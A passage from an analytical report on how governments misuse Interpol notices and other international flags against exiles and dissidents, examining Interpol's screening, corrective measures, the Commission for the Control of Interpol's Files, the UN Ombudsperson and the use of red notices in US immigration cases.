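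Grossman and Magri, in *The 2024 INTERPOL Repository of Practice*, note that screeners can supplement the requesting state's account only with limited open-source research. This may be enough to recognise an opposition leader, but it is much less useful for a factory owner whose dispute with a ministry was never reported in the press. In its 2024 guidance, Interpol tells reviewers to consider whether the requesting country has independent courts and a pattern of political prosecutions. Grossman and Magri complain that the guidance does not explain how much such a pattern should count when a case contains no direct evidence of abuse, and that it offers too few criteria for spotting a false financial charge.

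The guidance is firmer on terrorism. If only the requesting state considers a group terrorist, that state needs robust evidence linking the person to an ordinary crime. A listing like the UAE's should therefore not be enough to get a red notice.

The task force has a staff of 45, according to Freedom House figures cited by Red Notice Monitor. In 2023 Interpol's members issued nearly 24,000 red notices and wanted-person diffusions, which is more than 530 for each employee, or two to three every working day. This count excludes the requests the task force refused, other kinds of notice, and the roughly 86,000 red notices already in circulation, which it is also supposed to review. At that rate the staff cannot read most files closely, so the screening depends heavily on whether the first look picks out the files that need closer review.

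The review of old notices can miss an invalid one for years. In September 2025, officers at the border between Poland and Lithuania detained Aysoltan Niyazova, a member of the protest group Pussy Riot, on a notice from Turkmenistan. She had successfully challenged it in Croatia in 2022, but apparently nobody had deleted it. Interpol invalidated it in February 2026, 24 years after issuing it.

Interpol can also hide an entry from its members while it reconsiders the case, but only after someone questions the entry. The Belarusian filmmaker Andrei Hnyot was arrested in Serbia in October 2023, and on 3 November his lawyer asked Interpol to delete his data. Interpol blocked access to the data the following February, according to the press-freedom group CPJ.

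### What the 2,462 refusals consist of

In 2024 the task force refused or cancelled 2,462 red notices and wanted-person diffusions, a record. Red Notice Monitor's *Increasing number of Interpol Red Notices issued* puts the rise over 2023 at 54 percent. Interpol does not publish how many requests it examined, so the closest available comparison is with the number of alerts issued. The table combines the totals in that article with figures from Bromund and from *Deleted or cancelled Interpol notices and diffusions in 2024*, a summary of Interpol's data by the Australian law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis.

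| Year | Alerts issued | Refused or cancelled | Human rights grounds | Political or similar grounds | Other grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29,107 | 1,514 | – | – | – |
| 2021 | 23,716 | 1,319 | 161 | 370 | 788 |
| 2023 | 23,969 | 1,598 | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 15,548 red notices, plus diffusions | 2,462 | 111 | 194 | 2,157 |

Refusals reached a record total in 2024, but the whole increase came from "other grounds", which include incomplete paperwork, crimes that are not serious enough and a requesting state's failure to answer Interpol's questions. Between 2021 and 2024, refusals on political or similar grounds fell by almost half, and those on human rights grounds also fell.

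Red Notice Monitor suspects that this category conceals political misuse, and it may well be right. A screener who finds that a request for an opposition politician lacks a valid warrant can refuse it without deciding whether the prosecution is political. A bureau with a weak political case also has good reason not to answer questions about it. But a merely disorganised bureau would receive the same refusals. Since 88 percent of the 2024 refusals fall into this category, we can infer very little from the total about how many dissidents the task force protected.

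### Refugees

A grant of asylum is especially useful to a screener because another government has already examined the person's fear of persecution. Under its refugee policy, Interpol normally refuses requests from the country the refugee fled. International law forbids sending refugees back to persecution, so a notice seeking their return cannot achieve its purpose. ECBA's *Safeguarding INTERPOL's Systems* (2026), a report by an association of European defence lawyers, says the policy has considerably helped many vulnerable people, but that the task force is opaque about how it applies the policy.

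The policy works only if Interpol knows the person is a refugee. The accusing state has no reason to mention it, and the refugee may be afraid to. ECBA reports that many asylum seekers wait until their claim is settled before challenging a notice, because they fear the government they fled could see what they send to Interpol. Interpol also gives the requesting bureau its reasons for refusing a request. Unless Interpol words those reasons carefully, a refusal on refugee grounds would confirm to the government that its opponent has found asylum somewhere.

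Interpol may also pass the accusing state's information to the country that granted asylum. A host country needs to know if it has sheltered a murderer. But nobody has independently verified the information, and ECBA worries that it could pressure the host to reconsider a sound decision.

People who expect a state to target them through Interpol can warn the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files before any request arrives. ECBA wants Interpol to keep these warnings and apply them when a request comes in. Otherwise a refugee who learns that Interpol has nothing on file today has to keep checking. Even a stored warning would not be enough for diffusions, which reach foreign police by email before the task force has finished its review. The email carries a note that the review is incomplete, but ECBA considers this ineffective. It wants Interpol to review all diffusions before releasing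 them, or at least those from states with a poor record. Nikita Kulachenkov already had refugee status in Lithuania when police in Cyprus jailed him on a Russian diffusion.

The policy also does not clearly cover people still waiting for an asylum decision. Ivania Cruz and Rudy Joya, the Salvadoran lawyers in Spain, had applied for asylum but not yet received it when police detained Joya. ECBA proposes blocking notices until the host country decides. A real fugitive could exploit this by filing a hopeless claim, so the rule would work best where asylum decisions are quick.

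Former refugees have no guarantee of continued protection. In Britain, for example, people lose refugee status when they gain permanent settlement or citizenship. The Commission has said it would usually still protect them if the danger at home had not changed, but that statement does not bind it in later cases. ECBA says many refugees therefore choose not to apply for permanent status.

### Extra checks on particular states

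Interpol can impose "corrective measures" on a national bureau that keeps sending requests that break the rules. It may review everything from that bureau more closely, or suspend some or all of the bureau's rights to send requests. A long suspension needs approval from Interpol's Executive Committee.

On 10 March 2022, shortly after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Interpol announced measures against Russia. Disclose describes this as the first time Interpol had publicly put a member on a watch list. From then on, headquarters had to approve every Russian notice and diffusion, which closed the gap that lets diffusions go out unchecked, but only for Russia. Three months later Interpol extended the measures to messages written by Russian police.

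The measures stopped some abuse, such as the Russian requests aimed at the International Criminal Court. But Interpol still approved about 90 percent of what Russia sent. The authorities charged Igor Pestrikov, the magnesium plant shareholder, in June 2022, so the diffusion against him should have needed headquarters' approval. Interpol later removed it. Without Russia's approval rate from before March 2022, it is impossible to say how much difference the measures made. They may also have discouraged Russia from sending its worst requests, and the refusals would not reflect that.

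In April 2025 Interpol had six countries under corrective measures, including Russia, Belarus and Syria, according to a memo that Disclose obtained. Turkey was not among them, although the staff memo from three months earlier had described its non-compliant files. Interpol may have had a good reason, such as believing that Turkey was improving. But it doesn't publish a threshold for imposing measures, so outsiders cannot tell whether Turkey stayed below one or received special treatment.

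It is unclear whether the 2022 measures still apply to Russia. Disclose reported in January 2026 that Interpol had recently eased its checks on Moscow, and wrote in one article that the measures had been lifted. Russia was still on the list in April 2025, so any complete lifting must have come later. Charlie Magri, the former Interpol employee, told Tatlow that the measures may have been at least partly lifted, and Tatlow found that even specialist lawyers were not sure. In 2025, when Interpol may have relaxed the measures, its own staff recorded "flagrant violations" by Russia.

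Interpol told Tatlow that it keeps the measures confidential to encourage the country concerned to cooperate and to avoid politicising the process. Police do need Russia's help with ordinary murder cases, and publicity could make that help harder to get. But a judge considering a Russian request lacks important information if they don't know that Interpol distrusts the bureau that sent it.

Checking a state's record has limits even when the hub does it well. A government that has only just begun to abuse the system has no record of abuse to check. Extra checks on new requests also leave old ones in place. *Belarusian Red Notice Abuses Raises Questions for INTERPOL*, published by Sandra Grossman's law firm, Grossman Young & Hammond, argues that Interpol urgently needs to re-examine notices from any country that has been under corrective measures since 2016.

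### Less guarded channels

When a hub checks one kind of flag more closely, other kinds become more attractive to states that want to misuse the system. Interpol keeps red notices and wanted-person diffusions out of its searchable databases until the task force has approved them. Data in other notices and diffusions are visible immediately, with a warning that the review is not complete. Members also send each other messages and share databases of stolen property and passports.

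On 17 February 2023 the Russian bureau used Interpol's messaging system to ask police in Armenia and Germany to search their population, immigration, criminal and other registers for Armen Aramyan. The bureau did not mention that he was an exiled journalist who had founded a student magazine and covered protests in support of Alexei Navalny. Disclose also found that Turkey's bureau had given Russia detailed information about Lyubov Sobol, an anti-corruption activist close to Navalny, and Gleb Karakulov, a defector from Vladimir Putin's security service.

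Russia was under corrective measures when it asked about Aramyan and Karakulov. By February 2023 those measures were supposed to cover messages as well, so either they were not applied to messages in practice or the checks failed. Messages can also do harm unnoticed, since a person whose address has been sent to Moscow may never find out, whereas an arrest brings in a lawyer and a judge. Bromund reports that rule changes in 2024 reduced the general secretariat's ability to oversee the message system.

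Veronika Tsepkalo, an opposition figure, was stopped at the border between Albania and Greece because Belarus had reported her car as stolen. The task force's usual questions would have been little help, because a stolen-vehicle entry describes a car and contains no political charge. A screener would have had to connect the car with its owner and then find out who she was.

Passports are even easier to misuse. Interpol's database of lost and stolen travel documents relies on governments to report the passports they have issued, and they can report any of them at any time. In May 2017 Turkey cancelled the passport of the basketball player Enes Kanter Freedom, an open critic of President Erdoğan, while he was travelling through Romania. Interpol can remove an abusive entry, and its *Table of decision excerpts* includes a 2019 ruling against an entry in this database. But Interpol cannot make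 a government issue someone a passport. Bromund wants Interpol's members to pay higher dues so that the task force has enough staff to screen this database too.

These cases show that governments use the less guarded channels. They don't show how often governments do so because the main channel has become harder to use. As far as is known, corrective measures did not drive Turkey to cancel Freedom's passport. Belarus is a better example because it was already under supervision. A rise in its vehicle entries after supervision began would be much stronger evidence, but Interpol has not published those figures.

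The newest channel is the Silver Notice, a request to trace suspected criminal assets. Interpol (2026) announced on 1 December that its General Assembly had voted unanimously to make the notice permanent, after a pilot that began in January 2025. The notice has legitimate uses, since fraudsters and drug traffickers move money abroad much faster than prosecutors can send formal requests. Red Notice Monitor's *Silver Notices One Year On* reports that countries had shared more than 2,500 responses and traced or identified over 40 million dollars in assets.

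The Silver Notice pilot had some safeguards. According to Macfarlanes' *Interpol launches Silver Notices and framework targeting the proceeds of crime*, Interpol kept the notices out of public view and capped them at 500, split equally among 52 participating countries, or fewer than ten each. A state also had to supply evidence linking the assets to the crime. But the participants included Russia and Venezuela, and no judge has to approve a notice when Interpol issues it, according to the International Bar Association's *Silver bullet or Trojan Horse*. The pilot later grew to 81 participants.

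Lawyers and anti-corruption specialists disagree about how well Interpol screens Silver Notices. The Basel Institute on Governance's *Interpol Silver Notices* describes a strict legal review before any notice circulates. Ben Keith, a barrister who represents people flagged through Interpol, told Tatlow that a Silver Notice has fewer checks than a Red Notice and is "easier to get and harder to remove". He expects the notices to lead immediately to frozen accounts. That may be too strong, because each country decides under its own law what to do with the assets it finds, and banks could not copy a confidential notice into their compliance databases. Keith is also describing a risk, not a known case. Still, a tracing request can harm an exile even if nobody freezes anything. Belarus used accurate bank records from Poland and Lithuania to help imprison Ales Bialiatski, and a Silver Notice gives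 governments a new way to request such information.

### Whether screening works

Interpol and its critics both use the number of refusals as evidence. In a response published by Euronews (2023), Interpol argued that it refuses an extremely small percentage of requests. It counted 483 alerts refused or cancelled in 2021 on political or human rights grounds, out of 23,716 issued, or about 2 percent. Bromund's figures for the same grounds add up to 531, probably because some alerts broke both rules and were counted twice. Critics point to the record total in 2024 as a sign of widespread misuse.

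Neither argument works, because refusals rise with abuse and also with vigilance. If screeners rarely refuse a sound request, then roughly:

refusals = requests × share that break the rules × share of those that screeners catch

Suppose a hub receives 10,000 requests and refuses 200. It would publish the same figures whether 4 percent of the requests were abusive and its screeners caught half of them, or 20 percent were abusive and they caught a tenth. But 200 abusive flags would get through in the first case and 1,800 in the second.

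Bromund tries to get around this by comparing trends. Between 2019 and 2021, the number of alerts issued fell by 18 percent, while refusals and deletions fell by only 9 percent, so he infers that the rate of abuse may have risen. He admits that closer scrutiny could produce the same pattern. The breakdown by grounds makes the trend even harder to interpret, because political refusals fell by almost half between 2021 and 2024 while the total rose.

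Successful complaints seem a more promising, though imperfect, measure of screening because they reveal what it missed. In 2023 the Commission completed 500 admissible cases and found breaches of the rules in 342 of them. But complainants are not a typical sample, and some of the notices may have been issued before the task force existed, in which case they don't measure how well Interpol has screened requests since.

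The country figures that Interpol declines to release would remove some of this confusion if they separated refusals before circulation from later cancellations and matched each cancellation to the year of the original request. If early refusals rose and later cancellations fell, screening would probably have improved. If both rose, abuse would be the more likely cause, unless more people had begun to complain. Interpol would also need to break down "other grounds", as Red Notice Monitor recommends, so that readers could distinguish a missing document from a state's refusal to answer questions about a dissident.

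A random audit would be better still. Each year, Interpol could draw a few hundred approved requests, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and have a separate team investigate them thoroughly. This would give a minimum estimate of how many abusive flags get through, since even a careful audit would miss some well-invented fraud charges. To measure screeners' vigilance separately, Interpol could give them the same set of old requests every year and see whether they refused more of them.

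Interpol told Tatlow that its data rules prevent it from publishing figures for individual countries. An audit would still be possible, because Interpol could publish a single worldwide error rate without naming any country or person.

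## Independent review after a flag has been issued

Some abusive flags will get through however carefully a hub screens requests. The person named in a flag has the strongest reason to object and often knows facts the accuser left out. The effect of an objection depends on who hears it and what they can order.

Biersteker and van den Herik (2025), in *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions*, list what due process requires for people under UN sanctions, including notification, a fair hearing, independent review and an effective remedy. For flags in general, this comes to roughly six conditions:

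- The person learns that the flag exists.
- They can see the source's case and answer it.
- The reviewer is independent of both the source and the hub.
- The reviewer has to decide by a deadline.
- The hub has to obey the decision.
- Receivers delete their copies of the flag.

The last condition matters more for flags than for most legal decisions, because border police, banks and database companies may all have stored the accusation by the time a reviewer rules.

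### Interpol's Commission

The Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files considered five requests from individuals at its 1986 session. In 2024 it received a record 2,586 admissible requests, according to Red Notice Law Journal's *INTERPOL's CCF annual activity report for 2024* (2026).

Interpol (2016) adopted the Commission's statute, which took effect in March 2017. Five lawyers with different specialisms, such as human rights and police cooperation, rule on complaints. Anyone can complain in writing, free of charge, in Arabic, English, French or Spanish. The Commission has a month to decide whether a complaint is admissible. It then has four months to answer someone who only wants to know what Interpol holds on them, and nine months to rule on a request for deletion. Its rulings bind Interpol, which normally has another month to carry them out.

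Interpol had a selfish reason to agree to this. It is generally immune from lawsuits in national courts, but that immunity is easier to defend if people have a reasonable alternative to suing. ECBA, the association of European defence lawyers, quotes a former chair of the Commission, who warned the 2016 General Assembly that without an effective remedy Interpol "might be exposed to challenges to its immunity".

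The procedure is weakest at the start. The statute does not require Interpol to tell people that they are in its files, so they have to suspect it and ask. Such inquiries made up about 37 percent of the admissible requests in 2024, according to Red Notice Law Journal. Even those who ask may not find out, as the Commission complained to Interpol's General Assembly in 2021 that some national bureaus routinely forbid it to mention that data exist.

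Complainants also have to argue without seeing the other side's case. According to ECBA, whose members handle these complaints, the complainant usually submits arguments first, and the Commission then questions the national bureau that made the entry. The complainant usually receives the basic facts of the notice and often has 30 days for final comments, but sees the bureau's replies only as a summary in the final decision, even when the bureau does not object to disclosure. The UN Human Rights Committee, by contrast, sends each side's submissions to the other before it decides.

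A complainant who then finds a false statement in the replies can only ask for a revision, and must base the request on a newly discovered fact that could have changed the outcome. Such requests made up 18 percent of the total in 2024, and ECBA thinks late disclosure contributes to them. The Commission could send the replies with its invitation to comment, which would add little delay because the process already includes the 30 days.

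Some secrecy is legitimate, since police may need to protect an investigation and exiles have good reason to hide information from the government they fled. A bureau is supposed to justify each restriction, and the Commission has accepted that it may delete data if a bureau neither answers its questions properly nor allows disclosure. But ECBA has the impression that certain countries restrict information by default, even when the criminal file at home is open.

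### Who chooses the reviewers

The statute protects the Commission's members fairly well. They may not take instructions from any government, they select their own staff, and the General Assembly cannot cut their pay during their term. But the states whose notices they judge also nominate and elect them. Interpol scheduled elections for all seven seats at its General Assembly in Hong Kong from 30 November to 3 December 2026.

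Interpol's member countries elect each member of the Commission by simple majority in a secret ballot. Most of these countries are not fully free, so they could in principle elect a Commission that does what they want. They don't appear to have done so at the last election. In *Breaking Down the Latest News from INTERPOL's CCF*, Bromund (2026) credits the Commission members now finishing their terms with making it substantially more professional.

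The amendments that the General Assembly adopted in November 2025 are a more immediate problem. Under the 2016 statute, the Commission had free and unlimited access to everything in Interpol's system. Bromund, Magri and Grossman (2026), in *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute and Rules*, explain that it can now read direct messages between national bureaus only if a recipient allows it or if it learns of a possible violation. The Assembly had placed similar limits on the general secretariat a year earlier. Members exchanged more than 28 million messages in 2021. Somebody now has to alert the Commission before it can read a direct message, and the person the message concerns will rarely know that it exists.

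Another amendment bars the Commission from acting on a complaint while the secretariat is assessing whether the entry meets the rules, and the secretariat has no clear deadline for finishing. Bromund and colleagues give the example of someone who faces imminent extradition after being arrested on a red notice from before 2016 that nobody has fully checked. The Commission can temporarily block the notice, but the new rule might prevent it from doing so in time, depending largely on how the Commission interprets the rule.

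The same reform should also save time. The secretariat must now tell the Commission within 45 days whether Interpol holds any data on a complainant. In 2024 the secretariat sometimes took six months to answer, and the Commission could not begin its review until then.

The Assembly also gave the Commission new powers against dishonest complaints. The Commission can dismiss a complaint for serious abuse of its proceedings and report its suspicions to the secretariat, which can refer the matter to national police. McHenry and Kamara (2025), in *Speech by CCF Chairperson Teresa McHenry and Vice-Chairperson Mohamed Kamara*, report seeing misconduct that includes false documents, and they suspect members of national bureaus as well as complainants and their representatives. But an exile may hesitate to complain if doing so could lead to a police referral. The Commission can also tell Interpol about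 reprisals against complainants, though the amendments set no penalty for states that carry them out.

### How long complaints take and who wins

In 2024 the Commission took more than four months to handle 70 percent of access requests and more than nine months to handle 30 percent of deletion requests. It has only seven part-time members and around ten lawyers, according to Red Notice Monitor's *Reforming Interpol's Commission for the Control of Files*. McHenry and Kamara report that it closed 2,717 cases that year, 21 percent more than in 2023. With ten lawyers, that would average more than one case per lawyer every working day, although many were simple requests for access.

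McHenry expected the delays to be worse in 2025. The London law firm Kingsley Napley reports that the Commission's budget rose from €2.5 million in 2024 to €4 million in 2025, but the first four new employees arrived only that September and October. An online portal for complaints opened in March 2026. The figures for 2026 should therefore be the first to show whether the money has helped. The Commission usually publishes its annual report about a year after the end of the year it covers.

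Disclose reports that the Commission has acknowledged a fivefold rise in deletion requests over ten years. The growing number of notices, which Red Notice Law Journal gives as the main reason for the growth in requests, cannot fully explain it. Interpol issued about as many red notices and wanted-person diffusions in 2023 as in 2021, while admissible requests of all kinds nearly doubled, from 1,300 to 2,470. Part of the increase probably comes from people becoming more aware of the Commission, or of the possibility that they are in Interpol's files.

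ECBA complains that outsiders don't know what deadline a bureau has for answering the Commission, or what happens if it misses one. The accusing government can therefore keep a bad notice in force longer by answering slowly.

People who do get a decision often win. In 2024 the Commission found a breach of Interpol's rules in about 60 percent of deletion cases, and Disclose counts at least 322 complainants whose files the Commission removed. By Bromund's figures, the share of examined data that complied with the rules rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 32 percent in 2023 and 40 percent in 2024, which he calls "a very modest piece of good news".

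The overall success rate is misleading, however, because it includes cases in which the national bureau never answered the Commission and simple breaches that a single member can decide. The members decide the harder cases together, including those that require weighing political motives. They found that the data complied in 65 percent of these cases, so a state that defends its notice in a contested case usually wins.

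McHenry attributes part of the rise in compliance to bureaus that used to ignore the Commission and now reply, and she suggests they also understand its role better. This is welcome if those bureaus were just careless or short of staff. But a government that pursues dissidents can learn to reply on time and say the right things. The Commission could do little about a well-written false answer, because it does not test the evidence.

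Even a successful complainant gets a limited remedy. The ruling does not cancel the accusing state's own warrant. When Interpol deletes the data, it must notify the other countries that received it, and they can ask the Commission for its decision. But the statute gives the Commission no power over the databases of national police or banks. The Tajik activist Shabnam Khudoydodova says officers at European airports detained her three times after Interpol had removed her notice.

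### Kadi and the UN Ombudsperson

The Security Council created its own reviewer under pressure from European courts. When it began adding individuals to its sanctions list in 2000, they had no procedure for asking to be removed. From 2002 they could ask their own government to raise the matter with the government that had proposed listing them, but this was little use if their own government was unwilling. In 2006 the Council added a Focal Point, an office in the UN secretariat that forwarded people's requests to the relevant sanctions committee without giving an opinion.

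Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the UN's al-Qaida and Taliban list, challenged his asset freeze in the EU courts. The EU enforced the list through its own regulations, so he could challenge the regulation without suing the UN. In 2008 the Court of Justice ruled that European judges had to review the EU measure even though it only carried out a Security Council decision. According to *Echoes of Kadi* on EJIL: Talk!, part of the court's reasoning was that the UN's complaints process was diplomatic and had no independent arbiter.

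The judgment left Kadi on the UN list, but it meant European states might have to stop enforcing parts of the list. Biersteker and van den Herik write that people at the time feared this would weaken enforcement worldwide. In December 2009 the Council established the Office of the Ombudsperson to review removal requests and make a recommendation on each.

The Ombudsperson's office became much stronger in 2011. Until then, a single committee member could keep a name on the list by objecting to its removal. Now, if the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the committee removes it unless all 15 members agree to reject the recommendation or the Security Council takes up the case.

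In a second Kadi judgment, in 2013, the EU court held that European judges still had to review such listings themselves.

The Ombudsperson's procedure is better than Interpol's in some respects. The UN announces each listing in a press release and posts its reasons online, so people can find out what the committee accuses them of. The Ombudsperson does independent research, speaks to the states concerned and interviews the petitioner, whereas Interpol's Commission normally decides from written documents. But the Ombudsperson cannot force a state to share its intelligence, and states can obstruct the work in other ways. UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2021) records that one state said it would prevent the Ombudsperson from meeting a petitioner if he travelled there. They held the interview by video instead.

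The committee had decided 100 cases through the full process by early 2024, according to UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2024). It granted 70 requests, removing 65 people and 28 organisations from the list, and refused 30. By 26 September 2024, the UN Office of the Ombudsperson had accepted 111 petitions. As of January 2025, the committee had never overruled a recommendation to remove a name.

Requests now succeed less often. By late 2021 the committee had granted 65 of 88, or 74 percent, so it granted only five of the next 12. Twelve cases are too few to prove much. The most likely explanation is that people with the strongest cases applied first, since many names were added on little evidence in the rush after September 2001.

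The pattern of lawsuits suggests that the office has won some trust. Biersteker and van den Herik count 18 legal challenges to UN listings before the office began work in 2010, all but one over the counter-terrorism list. Nobody has brought a new challenge over that list since 2016, while people and companies on other UN lists have brought 17 since 2017. Some of this may be because the Council's newer sanctions affected different people. But people on the al-Qaida list can still lose their money and their freedom to travel, so they have as much reason to sue as anyone else.

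People still disagree about whether the office is independent enough. The Ombudsperson only makes recommendations, and the states that made the listing make the final decision. Biersteker and van den Herik conclude that this is an effective remedy in practice but not in law. Ombudspersons have also complained that they work on consultants' contracts, without the protection UN staff have. Switzerland made strengthening the office's institutional footing one of its priorities as a Council member in 2023 and 2024.

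The unbroken record of accepted recommendations may show that the committee respects the Ombudsperson's judgement. But an Ombudsperson who wants to preserve that record may instead be avoiding recommendations that all 15 members would reject or that would lead the Council to step in.

A person removed from the UN list can also remain on other lists based on the same accusation. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012, but the United States kept him on its own list until November 2014.

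### The UN lists without an Ombudsperson

The Ombudsperson covers only the al-Qaida and Islamic State list. In 2024, 520 of the UN's 864 individual designations were under sanctions on countries such as Libya and North Korea, so the office could not review them.

This is largely because the Council created the office in response to litigation, and almost all the early cases concerned a single list, which was also the longest. When people on other lists began going to court, researchers suggested separate reviewers for different kinds of sanctions, because a nuclear programme raises different questions from a civil war. Council members discussed the idea in April 2022, but some worried about creating a two-tier system. Most preferred to extend the Ombudsperson to every list but could not get everyone to agree.

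In July 2024 the Council settled for a stronger Focal Point. The office now has up to four months to gather information and two months for a dialogue between the listed person and the states involved. It then sends the committee a confidential report setting out the main arguments, but is not allowed to make an explicit recommendation. With no recommendation to overrule, the committee can keep a name on the list without all 15 members agreeing that it belongs there. As of January 2025, the UN had not yet put the new procedure into practice.

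Aisha Qadhafi, the daughter of Libya's former ruler, made her request through the old Focal Point. An EU court annulled the EU restrictions that mirrored her UN travel ban in April 2021, and the EU lost its appeal. But the UN's Libya committee did not lift the travel ban until October 2023, after the Libyan government had supported her request, which few exiles can expect their home government to do. Her assets were still frozen in January 2025.

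### Complaints about compliance databases

No single body reviews entries in all compliance databases. Someone listed in one can complain to the company or a data protection regulator, or go to court, but may have to repeat the process for each database. Britain has all three routes, and recent cases there show how much each can help.

Ismail Sezgin, whom Turkey listed, got World-Check to correct his entry but not to delete it. The correction added a warning about Turkey's listings, which gives a bank employee who reads it a reason to doubt the accusation. But the company that wrote the entry also decided the complaint, and a correction does not oblige a bank or payments firm that has already turned someone away to reconsider.

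Dmitry Navosha, the Belarusian exile in the Dow Jones database, had an independent reviewer, Britain's data protection regulator, but it would not question the Belarusian listing. This is understandable, because a data protection regulator mainly has to decide whether a record is accurate, and the record that Belarus had listed him was accurate even if the accusation was false. The regulator also had no rule like Interpol's ban on political cases to apply.

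Mehmet Baltaci did better with a legal claim over his entry, which ended in a settlement. Some accounts put the settlement at £10,000 in damages, and others at £190,000 in damages and costs. If both figures are right, his legal costs were about £180,000. Very few people could risk that much money on a claim worth £10,000. A settlement also sets no precedent, so the next person would have to argue the same points again.

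British law lets people ask a company what data it holds on them, and the company normally has a month to answer. All three men knew about their entries, but other people may first have to guess which company to ask.

### Whether review comes too late to help

Critics object that review comes after the damage is done and mainly helps people who can afford lawyers. Both points are largely true of Interpol. Paul Watson waited 13 years for Interpol to delete his red notice. The Commission decided Igor Pestrikov's case within its deadline, but by then he had lived with the Russian diffusion for almost two years. Yuriy Nemets, a Washington lawyer who specialises in removing notices, told Disclose that Interpol had improved its redress system but left it badly outdated.

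A late ruling can still help a great deal. Most red notices do not lead to immediate extradition but restrict people for years, so a ruling in the second year can spare them many more years of restrictions. The delays are a good reason to use temporary blocking more often, especially when another country has already granted asylum or refused extradition. They also strengthen the case for screening. Even with both, review would still be needed to correct the screeners' mistakes.

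The objection about money is harder to answer. Complaining to the Commission is free and does not require a lawyer, but the complainant must write in one of four languages, apply a test that involves weighing seven factors, and anticipate the accusing state's arguments without seeing them. A bus driver probably can't afford to hire someone to do this, as a factory owner can. Disclose points out that its count of successful complainants leaves out everyone who could not afford a lawyer. The Commission could show how much this matters by publishing success rates for people with and without lawyers. Earlier disclosure would help people without lawyers most, because they are the least able to guess what a police bureau might argue.

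Defenders of review can reply that rulings also help people who never complain, because they show which countries' requests are unreliable. If the Commission keeps overturning one country's notices, Interpol can check that country's other requests more carefully. The information to do this exists, since the leaked files showed that Russia had both the most complaints and the most overturned cases of any country, according to Amnesty International.

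Interpol does not seem to have used its power to act against member states consistently. It took measures against Russia only after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, although people had been complaining about Russian notices for years, and it has reportedly eased those measures while Russia still draws the most complaints.

Police forces, judges and banks outside Interpol can learn even less from the rulings. Interpol's *CCF sessions and decisions* states that all decisions are confidential and that the Commission publishes only some, without names. Tinsley, a barrister who built a search tool for these decisions, counts 65 published extracts since 2017. A judge cannot work out from so few extracts how often the Commission has overturned Russian or Tajik notices.

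Even if Interpol published complaint figures by country, they could also mislead. A government that pursues poor migrants may face very few complaints, and so look more reliable than one that pursues wealthy business people, who will file many well-argued ones. A low number of successful complaints against Tajikistan's thousands of red notices, for example, would not show that the notices were legitimate. A random audit of each country's notices would reduce this bias. The Commission already has a separate chamber that could do this, since it can carry out checks on its own initiative and issue binding decisions. It made three spot checks in 2024.

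## Refusal by receivers and penalties for states that abuse flags

The Commission's rulings bind Interpol, but the harm comes when police, immigration officers and banks act on an alert. These receivers can protect an exile long before any ruling by refusing to treat the alert as sufficient grounds for action. Other governments can also try to deter abuse by penalizing the states responsible.

### Arrest and extradition in the United States

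American law forbids police to arrest someone on another country's red notice alone. According to an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual entry, *Provisional Arrests And International Extradition Requests*, before an arrest the department checks whether the United States has an extradition treaty with the requesting country that covers the alleged crime. That country must then request a provisional arrest through diplomatic channels, and a federal prosecutor must file a complaint and obtain an American warrant.

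The rule protects people only while they stay in the United States. Lemon cites an estimate by the American Interpol bureau that about a third of Interpol's members treat a red notice as a provisional arrest warrant.

In December 2021 Congress passed the Transnational Repression Accountability and Prevention (TRAP) provision as part of the annual defence bill. The provision, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, bars federal agencies from extraditing anyone "based solely" on a red notice or diffusion. The ban changed little, because extradition already required much more than a notice. The provision also left out deportation, which is a far easier way to send someone home.

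### Red notices in deportation cases

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American deportation agency, can still detain noncitizens on the basis of red notices. *Disguised Extradition* (Bakst 2026) attributes this to ICE's wide discretion over immigration arrests. An immigration judge can then count the notice against the person when deciding whether to release them on bond, whether they qualify for and deserve asylum, and whether their testimony is credible. About 70 percent of people in immigration court have no lawyer.

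One woman, Hernandez-Lara, spent more than ten months in detention after a judge refused her bond solely because of a Salvadoran red notice. The notice cited the law she had allegedly broken but did not describe her alleged conduct. Immigration judges may also treat a notice as a sign that the person will flee, but a federal court in Michigan held in a different case that a red notice reduces the risk of flight.

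The main legal dispute is over how much a notice proves. Asylum law excludes people if there are "serious reasons for believing" that they committed a serious nonpolitical crime abroad. In 2020 the Board of Immigration Appeals ruled that the government needed only "some evidence" of such a crime, and that a red notice could be enough. The applicant then had to disprove it. The U.S. Department of Justice's own manuals supported both sides of the argument. The Board relied on another archived manual entry, *Interpol Red Notices*, which calls a notice "the closest instrument to an international arrest warrant in use today".

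Federal appeals courts have since raised the standard. The Eighth Circuit, reviewing the Board's decision, held in 2021 that "some evidence" was too little. Bakst counts at least four appeals courts that think a notice alone is probably not enough. But the Ninth Circuit has accepted a notice combined with a foreign arrest warrant. Bakst objects that the warrant adds almost nothing because it comes from the same government as the notice.

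Two documents from one accuser are not independent evidence, but a detailed document is still worth demanding because it gives the accused something specific to disprove. Bakst describes a Salvadoran man, whom she calls Jon, wanted on a red notice for a homicide in El Salvador. He could show that he was already living in the United States when it happened.

An ICE directive in force since 30 September 2023 goes further than the Board did. Its main promise is that the agency will not rely exclusively on these alerts, according to *ICE Issues Directive on INTERPOL Red Notices and Wanted Person Diffusions*, a notice from the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA). ICE says officers need a supervisor's approval to act on an alert and must request the documents behind it. They must also give the wanted person those documents and a meaningful opportunity to contest them. If officers follow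 the directive, the person can see more of the accuser's case than they usually would at Interpol's Commission.

Officers do not always follow the directive. Grossman Young's *Red Notices in Immigration Court* describes *Nazarenko v. Genalo*, in which a federal court in New York ruled in May 2026 that ICE had violated the directive. The agency had called the petitioner dangerous solely because of a Russian diffusion that was no longer active. It had not investigated the claim that the diffusion was political, and it had ignored the petitioner's clean criminal record and seven years of attending immigration appointments. The court used the directive as a standard, but ICE can withdraw it at any time without notice.

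Most of the evidence that notices still affect immigration cases comes from cases like these. Bromund writes that removal on a red notice is not routine, but that even a failed attempt punishes the victim by forcing them into a long and expensive legal fight. ICE announced in 2021 that it had deported nearly 1,800 people wanted in their home countries, many of whom may have been real fugitives. It does not publish how many of its arrests begin with a notice, so nobody outside the agency can tell whether the directive has reduced those arrests.

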